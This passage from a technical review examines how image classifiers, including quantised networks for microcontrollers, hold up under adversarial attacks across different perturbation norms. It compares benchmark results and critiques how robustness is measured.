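Here z_y is the network's raw score for the correct category, z_i is its score for any other category, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so this attack still works when the usual loss goes flat. The formula needs at least three categories, so it does not work on a detector choosing between "person" and "no person". The third attack looks for the nearest point where the answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein retested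 more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

A fixed suite of attacks can still miss weaknesses. *Auto-ART* cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. An adaptive attack goes further because it is designed around how a particular defence works. For example, some defences that clean each picture with an image generator before classifying it looked strong until Kassis, Hengartner and Yu computed the gradients through the generator correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public ranking, invites evaluations with adaptive attacks. It also warns that researchers had tried new attacks on the same few public models so often that some attacks may have overfitted to them.

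One sign of masking is that a gradient-free or transfer attack beats a gradient attack with full access to the network. *Auto-ART* automates this comparison and also checks the size of the gradients and their sensitivity to noise. It caught 92% of 12 known examples. However, it treats large gradients as the warning sign, whereas in the example above the gradient vanishes.

If one set of permitted changes contains another, worst-case accuracy under the larger set cannot be higher. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested an L∞-trained Inception V3 network on 224 × 224 pixel pictures, each with 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.25 gives an L2 length of 97, so an L2 budget of 100 permits every change that an L∞ budget of 0.25 does, and many more. Yet accuracy was 41.5% under one-step FGSM at L∞ 0.25 and 91.2% under five-step PGD at L2 100. If both budgets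 use the same scale, the L2 attack failed to find harmful perturbations for about half of the pictures.

### Counting the pictures that withstand every attack

Suppose a classifier labels ten unaltered pictures correctly. One attack fools it on pictures 1 to 4 and another on pictures 4 to 7. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average and the worst single result are both 60%. But the classifier labels only pictures 8, 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so the union accuracy is 30%.

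Union accuracy depends on how many pictures fool the classifier under both attacks, so the two separate figures do not determine it. If both attacks had fooled the classifier on the same four pictures, union accuracy would be 60%, and if they had shared none, it would be 20%. Union accuracy is the relevant figure for security because an attacker who can try both attacks needs only one to work. AutoAttack reports a union, but over four search methods within one family. Most tests across families report average accuracy or accuracy under the worst single attack, and both can be considerably higher than union accuracy.

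### What the tests from 2019 to 2023 found

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories, each against one attack type at one perturbation budget. The five attack types were L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping, and changes to an image's JPEG coefficients. The team then tested every network against 32 attacks covering all five types.

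Training against strong warping raised accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under every other attack, so protecting against one family can weaken protection against others. L2 training did slightly worse than L∞ training against L∞ attacks and better against all other attacks. The pattern held across the range of budgets, so it probably doesn't come from an unlucky choice of budget.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA and added attacks that imitate fog, snow and striped noise. Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the benchmark scores a model relative to what training against the attack itself can achieve:

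score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack, at the same budgets)

A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained on the attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks not used in training: L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and striped noise. The L2 budget is on the scale from 0 to 1.

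| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Average score, six unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L∞ training at 4/255 tripled the average score on unseen families, so a good deal of protection carried over. Increasing the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the L∞ score by 6.5 points but lowered the average for the other families by 4.7. An engineer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have wrongly concluded that the 16/255 network was more robust. L2 training gave the best average and helped against every attack except fog. Training against both L∞ and L2 doubled the computation and added only 0.2 points.

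In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues moved to the full ImageNet dataset and a partly new set of eight attacks. All eight use PGD to search, so only the attack family is new. Here PGD adjusts the settings of an effect, such as the brightness of each snowflake, rather than adjusting pixel values directly. The researchers also checked in a human study that people could still recognise the altered pictures. The table gives plain accuracies for three ResNet-50 networks.

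| Test attack | Ordinary training | L∞ training, 8/255 | L2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Wood (an overlaid ring pattern) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch (bars with shifted colours) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic (warping) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
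| Gabor (striped noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average of the eight unseen attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

L∞ training carried over best to the wood, snow and glitch effects, though the network still misclassified at least three quarters of those images. The training gave practically no protection against polygons or striped noise. Much more protection carried over in a larger network, a vision transformer (a newer type of network) trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. Its accuracy was 52.6% under the JPEG attack and 47.2% under the wood pattern, but only 8.1% under polygons.

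A model can also do fairly well on these attacks without L∞ robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, averaged 19.2% on the eight attacks but scored 0.0% under L∞. Its average was nearly twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50, although the two models differ greatly in size and training data. A high L∞ score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform on visible, structured changes.

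*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) widened the comparison to 16 defended models, nine attack types and 20 strengths of each. Its main measure, the competitiveness ratio, also compares a model with the best available one. If a model keeps 20% accuracy under an attack where the best model keeps 40%, its ratio for that attack is 50. The defences had made progress on average across the attacks, but all 16 models did worse than random guessing under their worst attack. This is possible because the attacker steers the classifier toward wrong answers. The worst case is the lowest accuracy under any single attack, so union accuracy over all 180 attacks can only be the same or lower. The worst-case result depends partly on the strength of the strongest attacks tested.

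Dai and colleagues also measured how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of nearly equal strength. A model trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50 should be almost as accurate at 0.51. This measurement is useful to engineers who cannot predict an attack's exact strength.

### How the choice of budgets shapes the comparison

Comparing norms requires a budget for each, but there is no formula for finding the L2 budget equivalent to an L∞ budget of 8/255, so researchers mostly use conventional values. The table compares the conventional L2 and L1 budgets with the largest change that the L∞ budget permits, which shifts every value in the image by 8/255.

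| Dataset | L∞ budget | L2 length of the largest L∞ change | L2 budget | L1 size of the largest L∞ change | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 96 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3 | 2,361 | 40 |

On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget is 29% of the L2 norm of the largest perturbation the L∞ budget allows, and on ImageNet it is 49%. The L1 budget is 12% of that perturbation's L1 norm on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on ImageNet. Relative to the L∞ budget, the L2 budget is therefore larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the L1 budget is smaller.

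These ratios are not enough to determine which attack is stronger, because the smaller budgets allow more concentrated changes. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by only about 2/255, well within the L∞ budget of 8/255 used in training. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move 12 values from their minimum to their maximum, far beyond that L∞ budget.

Garaev and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained against L∞ attacks and one against L2, and concluded that models resist L1 attacks well and that L∞ attacks are the most dangerous. But their L1 budget was much smaller than the conventional one, and their L∞ budget was much larger. The L∞-trained network scored 87% both on unaltered pictures and under an L1 attack with a budget of 0.5, which is only enough to change one value by half its range and is a twenty-fourth of the conventional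 12. Accuracy fell to 5.2% under an L∞ budget of 0.25, about eight times the conventional one.

Garaev and colleagues partly recognised this in the journal version, *Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024). They found that L∞ perturbations of 0.03 far exceeded their L2 budget of 0.25 in L2 length, with the largest reaching about 1.66. They suggest that this mismatch may explain why the L∞ attacks did more harm.

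When the attack budgets are more closely matched, protection drops moderately in both directions. Under L2 changes of 0.5, the L∞-trained network kept 66.3% and the L2-trained network kept 75%. Under L∞ changes of 0.025, the L∞-trained network kept 68.3% and the L2-trained network kept 54%.

*Auto-ART*, from April 2026, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all built to resist L∞ changes. Their mean robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower averaged across norms than under L∞ attacks, and 23.5 points lower under L1, the worst norm. The drops agree in direction with other work, but their sizes are unreliable. The test used a single L1 attack, EAD, with budgets from 1 to 10, and two L2 attacks with budgets from 0.1 to 2. The L∞ budgets went up to 0.3, almost ten times the standard. *Auto-ART* doesn't explain how it combined such different budgets into one figure per norm. Its abstract also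 gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points in its results.

The ten models averaged about 64% accuracy under L∞ attacks, so a 23.5-point loss would leave them with roughly 40% under the worst norm. Stronger L1 attacks at the conventional budget reduce accuracy to far below that.

### Searching for the smallest harmful change

A minimum-norm attack avoids having to choose one perturbation budget, because a single run gives robust accuracy at every budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer on each picture. Suppose it finds sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3 on five pictures. Three of these are larger than 0.5 and one is larger than 1, so robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1.

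Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) combined several such attacks and kept the smallest change that any of them found for each picture. They built the combination by repeatedly adding the attack run that improved the result most for the computation it used. They did this on 17 models and checked the outcome on 13 others. They tested all 30 models under four norms, including norms the models had never trained against.

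The table averages their CIFAR-10 results at the conventional budgets. It omits a model trained against three norms at once and an L∞-trained model whose accuracy fell to 0% even under L∞ attacks.

| Trained against | Models | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 11 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 9.6% |
| L2 | 4 | 37.8% | 73.6% | 33.6% |
| L1 | 1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| L0 | 2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

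L∞ training protected well against small L2 changes but hardly at all against L1 changes. None of the 11 L∞-trained models kept more than 15.4% accuracy under L1 attacks. L2 training protected more evenly across the norms. The L0-trained models failed almost completely under the other three norms.

The models in the table differ in size and training data, but two allow a closer comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group. The L∞-trained model scored 57.4% under L∞ attacks and 4.4% under L1 attacks, while the L2-trained model scored 44.0% and 43.6%. The L2-trained model looks like the better choice for an engineer who doesn't know which of the two attacks to expect, since it scores 13 points lower under L∞ but 39 points higher under L1.

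The ten ImageNet models, all trained against L∞, averaged 43% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 20% under L1 and 14% under L2. Every one did worse under L2 than under L1, whereas every L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model in the table did worse under L1. The conventional attack budgets are a likely reason for the difference, since the L2 budget is relatively larger on ImageNet and the L1 budget relatively much smaller. The finding that models are weakest against L1 therefore applies to CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets and does not hold in general.

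The full curves show that the weakness on CIFAR-10 does not come only from choosing a budget of 12. Scionis and colleagues score each model by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an ideal model that matches, on each picture, whichever tested model is most robust. Under L1, the L∞-trained models in the table scored between 22 and 32, and the L1-trained one scored 82. The best model under L∞ came sixteenth out of 20 under L2.

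The L1-trained model scored 63 under L0 attacks, not far below the best L0-trained model's 72. The L0-trained models scored only 12 and 17 under L1 attacks, so protection can evidently carry over between two families in only one direction.

Even within a single norm, the budget affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

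Protection carried over much better between search methods within a family than between families. On the 13 models held back for checking, accuracy under the new combination and under AutoAttack differed by only 0.2 points on average for L∞ attacks at the conventional budgets. The networks evidently resisted most perturbations in the L∞ set, not only those that one attack finds. Thorough training matters because one-step FGSM training can leave a network resistant to little besides FGSM. Under L2, the new combination lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average.

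These figures are upper limits, and the combination uses only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot fairly test a model that masks its gradients, so a quantised classifier would also need a test with Square Attack or a similar attack. They also did not include patches or semantic attacks.

### When the attacker has to use another network

The tests above mostly give the attacker full access to the network, but an attacker targeting someone else's device will more often have to rely on a transfer attack. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation on three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers trained 240 networks, one for each combination of two picture sources, three network designs, four balances between the categories and ten training strategies. With 13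 attacks, this came to about 130,000 evaluations.

Seven of the attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack, searched for perturbations on ordinarily trained networks. The other six were simple edits that need no network, such as blur, greyscale or a black box over part of the picture. The training was lighter than the usual min–max method because only 20% of the training pictures were altered, and most strategies prepared them in advance. This lighter training may be why most strategies barely reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The budget for FGSM and PGD training, though, was 0.2, more than six times the standard 8/255.

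Generating new adversarial examples during training, with a gradually rising budget, protected best against strong attacks, cutting their success rate by up to 97%. Training on the simple edits gave smaller but steadier gains and did poorly against strong attacks.

In 20.5% of all comparisons, the attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained network than against an ordinary one. The average increase in these cases was 36%, relative to the original success rate. If an attack fooled a network on 2% of pictures before the training and 3% after it, the increase is 50%, though the attack fools only one more picture in a hundred. The training rarely made strong attacks more successful, and nearly three quarters of the failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded on at most a fifth of the pictures.

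Failures were much more common when the attacker's network differed from the target. Pairs that differed in picture source, design and balance make up a quarter of all pairs and account for 28.7% of the failures. Pairs that matched in all three make up 4.2% of all pairs but account for only 1.6% of the failures, so they failed about a third as often.

DeepFool, an L2 attack, accounted for 24% of the failures, although it was only one of the seven network-based attacks. This may reflect DeepFool's weakness rather than poor carry-over from L∞ training to another family, because a small absolute change counts as a large relative one when an attack is weak. Square Attack, which was among the weakest attacks in the study, accounted for another 22%. DeepFool's images probably transfer weakly too, because it stops as soon as it has fooled the network it runs on.

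## What do tests on models built for IoT devices show?

Costa and Pinto tested attacks and defences on networks small enough to run on a microcontroller. Adversarial training with PGD protected these networks well against very small L∞ changes and somewhat against L2 changes. The results for the 8-bit versions may overstate their robustness, because rounding can stop an attack from finding harmful perturbations even when they exist close to the input.

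### Three small models and ten attacks

Costa and Pinto tested three classifiers, for CIFAR-10, person detection and coffee-plant diseases, in 32-, 16- and 8-bit form. The coffee-plant pictures are much larger than the others. After training, they quantised the networks using the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common software package for running networks on microcontrollers.

Six of the ten attacks need gradients, which these quantised networks do not provide. Costa and Pinto therefore ran those six on the 32-bit version of each network, rounded the resulting images, and gave them to the 16- and 8-bit versions. This is a transfer attack with an unusually good substitute, since the 32-bit network differs from its quantised versions only by rounding. The other four attacks (ZOO, Square Attack, Boundary Attack and GeoDA) need only a network's probabilities or labels, so they could also attack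 the quantised versions directly.

AutoAttack could change each value by at most 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and person detection, about one brightness level of an 8-bit camera, and by at most 0.009 on coffee plants. Costa and Pinto chose these settings to push an undefended 32-bit network below the accuracy of random guessing, which often takes only tiny changes. The usual budget of 8/255 is about eight times as large as 0.004, so their robust accuracies are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

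### What rounding does to a perturbation

Rounding can erase a perturbation or enlarge it, an effect known as quantisation shift. Suppose a device stores values in steps of 0.008, with neighbouring levels at 0.496 and 0.504. It rounds an image value of 0.497 to 0.496. If an attacker adds 0.002, the new value of 0.499 still rounds to 0.496, so the change disappears. If the attacker adds 0.004, the new value of 0.501 rounds to 0.504, so the network receives a change of 0.008, twice what the attacker added.

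The effect is clear in the CIFAR-10 results. The table covers the five gradient attacks that change nearly the whole picture. The second column gives the total change divided by the number of changed values, using Costa and Pinto's figures for both.

| Attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 model | Average change per value | Accuracy at 32 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.0006 | 0.0% | 68.7% |
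| C&W, L2 | 0.0010 | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0031 | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0044 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

Eight-bit values between 0 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a change much smaller than 0.002 usually rounds away. The first three attacks made changes that small and lost most of their effect. The last two made larger changes and worked almost as well on the 8-bit network as on the original. An attacker can therefore get past this protection by making slightly larger changes, which would still be hard to see.

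Rounding also hinders attacks that query the quantised network directly, because a small trial change often leaves the output unchanged. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients on the CIFAR-10 models by making small changes and measuring the difference in output. On average, 70% of the gradient entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits. ZOO, which estimates gradients in a similar way, made no changes to the 8-bit network's pictures and left its accuracy at 87.5%, but the pictures ZOO built on the 32-bit version reduced it to 39.6%. Under Square Attack with an L∞ budget, the 8-bit network kept 82.3% accuracy when attacked directly and 29.9% when the pictures came from the 32-bit version. The gaps between direct and transferred attacks point to gradient masking.

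### Does quantisation move the decision boundary away?

Costa and Pinto also conclude that images lie further from the decision boundary in networks with fewer bits, which would make 8-bit networks actually more robust. Their evidence comes partly from attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack reduced the 32-bit and 8-bit networks to similar accuracy, 7.7% and 6.5%, but its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.19 on the 32-bit network and 1.38 on the 8-bit network. The gap was also large on coffee plant images, where the averages were 7.15 and 25.56.

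But the AutoAttack results suggest the opposite. Changing each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 0.004 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of at most 0.22, and such changes reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Most pictures therefore have a harmful perturbation far shorter than 1.38. Rounding may have enlarged some of AutoAttack's changes, but hardly sixfold. More likely, Boundary Attack searched badly on the 8-bit network and stopped at perturbations much larger than necessary.

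The second explanation that Costa and Pinto give for poor transfer to quantised networks is gradient misalignment, which means that the gradients of the two versions point in different directions. They measure it with the cosine similarity:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

Here g and h are the gradients of the two networks for the same picture. Their similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At 0, a small step along one gradient has no first-order effect on the other network's loss. For example, the gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of (2 − 2) / 5 = 0.

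Costa and Pinto converted the quantised networks back to 32-bit numbers to get their gradients. The similarity between these gradients and the original network's was 0.99 for coffee plants and 0.00 for the other two models, even at 16 bits. The zeros are hard to reconcile with the attack results, because AutoAttack relies largely on the 32-bit network's gradients and its pictures still cut accuracy to 9.8% on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and 2.2% on the 8-bit person detector. If the gradients were unrelated, the attack's changes to the pictures would have acted like faint random noise, which rarely fools a classifier. Gradient misalignment may weaken some attacks, but quantisation shift explains the pattern in the table better.

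### How much adversarial training protected the small models

Costa and Pinto tested three kinds of adversarial training, each for 50 passes through the data. All three capped L∞ changes at 0.008 (about 2/255), a quarter of the standard limit.

- PGD training took ten steps of 0.0008 per picture.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training made its pictures with the same PGD attack but used another loss, which measures how far the network's internal representations of altered pictures lie from those of the originals.
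- Ensemble training used PGD and FGSM examples built on other networks.

The table shows results for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. The first three attacks transfer from the 32-bit version of the same trained network, and the other four query the 8-bit network directly.

| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | No defence | PGD | Sinkhorn | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 87.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 85.6% |
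| AutoAttack (L∞) | 9.8% | 73.2% | 72.3% | 8.2% |
| C&W (L∞) | 5.6% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 78.4% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 77.4% |
| Square Attack (L∞) | 82.3% | 79.0% | 73.6% | 66.0% |
| Square Attack (L2) | 67.8% | 54.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| Boundary Attack (L2) | 6.5% | 79.5% | 17.3% | 83.5% |
| GeoDA (L2) | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

The clearest result is against AutoAttack, where PGD training raised accuracy from 9.8% to 73.2% and Sinkhorn training did about as well. However, AutoAttack's budget of 0.004 was only half the training budget. Under C&W, an attack from the same family, accuracy was just 18.0%. C&W has no fixed budget, and its largest changes averaged about 0.02, more than twice the training budget. The gap between 73.2% and 18.0% is therefore mainly due to the size of the perturbations.

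Ensemble training gave practically no protection against AutoAttack, even though the attack's perturbations were well within the budget used in training. The network evidently learned to resist examples built on other networks but not those built on a full-precision copy of itself. This is a harsh test, because ensemble training is designed for attackers who have only a different network to use as a substitute. Costa and Pinto suggest that training with stronger attacks would have helped.

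The results for the other two models follow much the same pattern.

| Model, 8 bits | Test | No defence | PGD | Sinkhorn | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detection | Unaltered pictures | 91.0% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| | AutoAttack (L∞) | 2.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% | 2.3% |
| | C&W (L∞) | 3.3% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 0.5% |
| | DeepFool (L2) | 69.9% | 43.6% | 28.3% | 70.4% |
| | Square Attack (L∞) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 36.5% |
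| | Square Attack (L2) | 64.6% | 83.5% | 74.2% | 42.5% |
| Coffee plants | Unaltered pictures | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| | AutoAttack (L∞) | 9.5% | 76.9% | 75.5% | 10.4% |
| | C&W (L∞) | 3.3% | 29.5% | 25.1% | 7.0% |
| | DeepFool (L2) | 40.6% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 38.1% |
| | Square Attack (L∞) | 78.7% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 83.5% |
| | Square Attack (L2) | 65.2% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 68.0% |

PGD training reduced clean accuracy by one point in the coffee-plant model, almost six points in the CIFAR-10 model and 12.5 points in the person detector. The person detector's error rate on ordinary pictures more than doubled, from 9.0% to 21.5%. Few doorbell makers would accept that loss in exchange for protection against changes of about two brightness levels.

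Some of these figures are imprecise. The PGD-trained person detector has a higher accuracy under Square Attack (88.0%) than on unaltered pictures (78.5%), which should not happen if both tests use the same pictures. The results of direct attacks on the PGD-trained networks are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 pictures. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about seven points either way. Large differences between defences are still informative, but most of the differences between PGD and Sinkhorn training are too small to be.

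Two results look wrong or at least unexplained. Boundary Attack left the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 17.5% accuracy at 16 bits but 79.5% at 8 bits, although its perturbations were larger at 8 bits. On coffee plants, GeoDA reduced almost every version of every network to 5% or less, but Costa and Pinto list 93.6%, 6.4% and 86.8% for the three bit widths after Sinkhorn training. The first two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have entered accuracy lost instead of accuracy kept.

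### Why DeepFool seems to show that training does harm

According to the tables, PGD training lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under DeepFool from 78.4% to 43.4%. This drop does not necessarily mean that training weakened the network, because DeepFool keeps enlarging its perturbation until the classification changes. On a 32-bit network it nearly always succeeds, so the remaining accuracy means little and the useful result is the size of the perturbation it needed.

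| Average L2 length of DeepFool's perturbations | No defence | PGD | Sinkhorn | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Person detection | 0.22 | 2.80 | 2.88 | 0.06 |
| Coffee plants | 0.80 | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.85 |

After PGD training, DeepFool had to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, thirteen times as large on person detection and twice as large on coffee plants. The 8-bit accuracy fell because of quantisation shift, so accuracy alone wrongly suggests that the training made the networks easier to attack. DeepFool needed such small changes against the undefended network that rounding erased most of them. Against the trained network it needed changes of about 0.005 per value, which survived rounding.

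Costa and Pinto also report a figure of 17.20%, which they describe as the largest "adversarial accuracy loss" for AutoAttack and C&W when pictures move from a trained 32-bit network to its quantised version. The figure is the difference between the 42.6% accuracy that the PGD-trained person detector kept under C&W at 8 bits and the 25.4% it kept at 32 bits. It therefore measures how much less effective the attack was on the 8-bit network, not the accuracy left after the attack or the accuracy the attack took away.

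From such differences, Costa and Pinto conclude that none of the training methods reduces the transfer of adversarial examples. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a small difference means that the quantised network is about as vulnerable as its own 32-bit version. PGD training still raised the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images by more than 63 points.

### Did L∞ training help against L2 attacks?

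Square Attack offers the best comparison between families, because Costa and Pinto ran the same search method under both norms. The 32-bit results are more reliable than the 8-bit ones, because the attack kept to its budgets at 32 bits but exceeded the L2 budget at 8 bits. On the trained 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, the L2 perturbations had an average length of 2.23 against a budget of 1, and the excess was similar on the other two models.

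| Model, 32 bits | L∞, no defence | L∞, PGD training | L2, no defence | L2, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.1% | 66.0% | 47.3% | 63.5% |
| Person detection | 37.6% | 81.0% | 45.3% | 76.0% |
| Coffee plants | 59.4% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 60.0% |

The L∞ budget was 0.015, nearly twice the training budget, and the L2 budget was 1 for the CIFAR-10 model and 2 for the other two. PGD training helped all three models, with gains of 60, 43 and 29 points under L∞ and 16, 31 and 26 points under L2. Some protection therefore carried over to the new attack family, as it does in large networks, although Square Attack is a fairly weak test of how much.

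The results for label-based attacks suggest the same about perturbation size. On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, PGD training raised the average L2 length that Boundary Attack needed from 0.19 to 0.81, and raised accuracy under the attack from 7.7% to 18.5%. An attacker with enough queries can still find these larger perturbations.

### Distillation and filters

Defensive distillation, an older method, trains a student network on the softened probabilities of a teacher, without adversarial examples. Engineers soften the probabilities by dividing the network's scores by a number called the temperature, which Costa and Pinto set to 20. Defensive distillation initially appeared to work well on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits, accuracy was 65.1% under AutoAttack and 71.0% under Square Attack with an L∞ budget, compared with 7.1% and 6.1% for the undefended network.

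The distances barely changed. DeepFool needed an average L2 length of 0.09, compared with 0.08 before, and Boundary Attack needed 0.19 in both cases to bring accuracy below 10%. Distillation appears to have masked the gradients. A student trained at a temperature of 20 tends to produce very large scores once they are no longer divided by the temperature, so its probabilities sit close to 0 or 1 and hardly respond to small changes. Square Attack relies on those probabilities and so has little to guide its search, whereas Boundary Attack uses only the labels.

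The other two defences clean a picture before the network classifies it. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels. With this filter, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept between 70.6% and 82.5% accuracy under all seven attacks, and the person detector kept more than 93% under all five attacks used on it. The filter did much worse on coffee plants, where accuracy fell to 14.4% under AutoAttack and 15.2% under C&W. The attacks had changed far more pixels in those pictures, so smoothing mixed each pixel with other altered values.

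Pixel Defend uses an image generator to rebuild each picture. With this defense, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 55.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 37.5% under GeoDA, both lower than with Feature Squeezing. The generator also has more than two million weights, too many for these chips. Feature Squeezing can run on a microcontroller that has hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic.

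These results are best treated as upper limits. Because filters can mask gradients, Costa and Pinto made the adversarial examples against the networks without filters and then passed them through the filters. An adaptive attack could search for perturbations that survive smoothing, but they did not try one. They propose combining PGD training with Feature Squeezing, which sounds sensible for chips with the right circuitry, but they did not test the combination.

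### A copied network removes most of the apparent protection

The transfer attack by Huckelberry and colleagues, which used a copy of the target network, tests more directly whether quantisation protects a network. It lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, to 38.0%. Square Attack under L2, the best direct attack that uses probabilities, lowered a similar network's accuracy by only 19.7 points.

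The comparison is inexact because Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for direct attacks from Costa and Pinto, who used a different norm and budget for those attacks. In the same comparison, label-based attacks reduced accuracy more than attacks made using the copied network. Boundary Attack lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 81.0 points and GeoDA lowered it by 74.5, though both need thousands of queries per picture.

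Huckelberry and colleagues also gave the same altered pictures to both versions of the target, which is a fairer test of quantisation. The 32-bit version fell from 84.8% to 40.2%, a loss of 44.6 points, so the 8-bit version was no safer. Their numbers support a simpler explanation than the one they give: the two versions are about equally vulnerable, and direct attacks have trouble finding the weak points of the 8-bit one. They argue that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware, since other attacks do better than theirs on 32-bit networks.

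Earlier claims that quantisation makes networks more robust therefore need qualifying. Rounding removes very small perturbations, but a budget of a few brightness levels is enough to get past it. It also makes direct attacks slower or less successful, though an attacker can avoid this by building the examples on an unquantised network.

Access to the original 32-bit network helps an attacker much more than access to a copy. With a budget about one eighth as large, AutoAttack images built on the original network cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 9.8%. A manufacturer that quantises a public model and ships it otherwise unchanged gives attackers this access.

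The copied network was also much less effective against person detection. The 8-bit detector's accuracy fell 10.4 points to 75.7% under PGD and 12.7 points to 73.4% under FGSM. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with only two categories has one fairly simple boundary, so a picture must be changed more to cross it, and that yes-or-no answers reveal less to someone copying the network. The copies' lower accuracy, about 70% to 72% compared with 85.6% for the detector, probably also weakened the attack.

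Huckelberry and colleagues attacked the benchmark's ordinary networks, none of which was adversarially trained. Their results show that quantisation alone protects little, but not how an adversarially trained and quantised network would do against the same attack. There is some reason to expect it to do better, since the adversarially trained ResNet-20 that Li and colleagues quantised to 8 bits kept 46.6% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, even though that attack had access to the network's gradients.

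### Jacobian regularisation and three-valued weights

Adversarial training is not the only way to make a network less sensitive to its input. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L(w, x, y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖², where ‖J(x)‖² = Σₖ Σ_d (∂zₖ/∂x_d)²

Here zₖ is the network's score for category k, x_d is one value in the picture, and J(x), the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every value. λ sets the strength of the penalty. When these derivatives are small, a slight change to the picture changes the scores only slightly.

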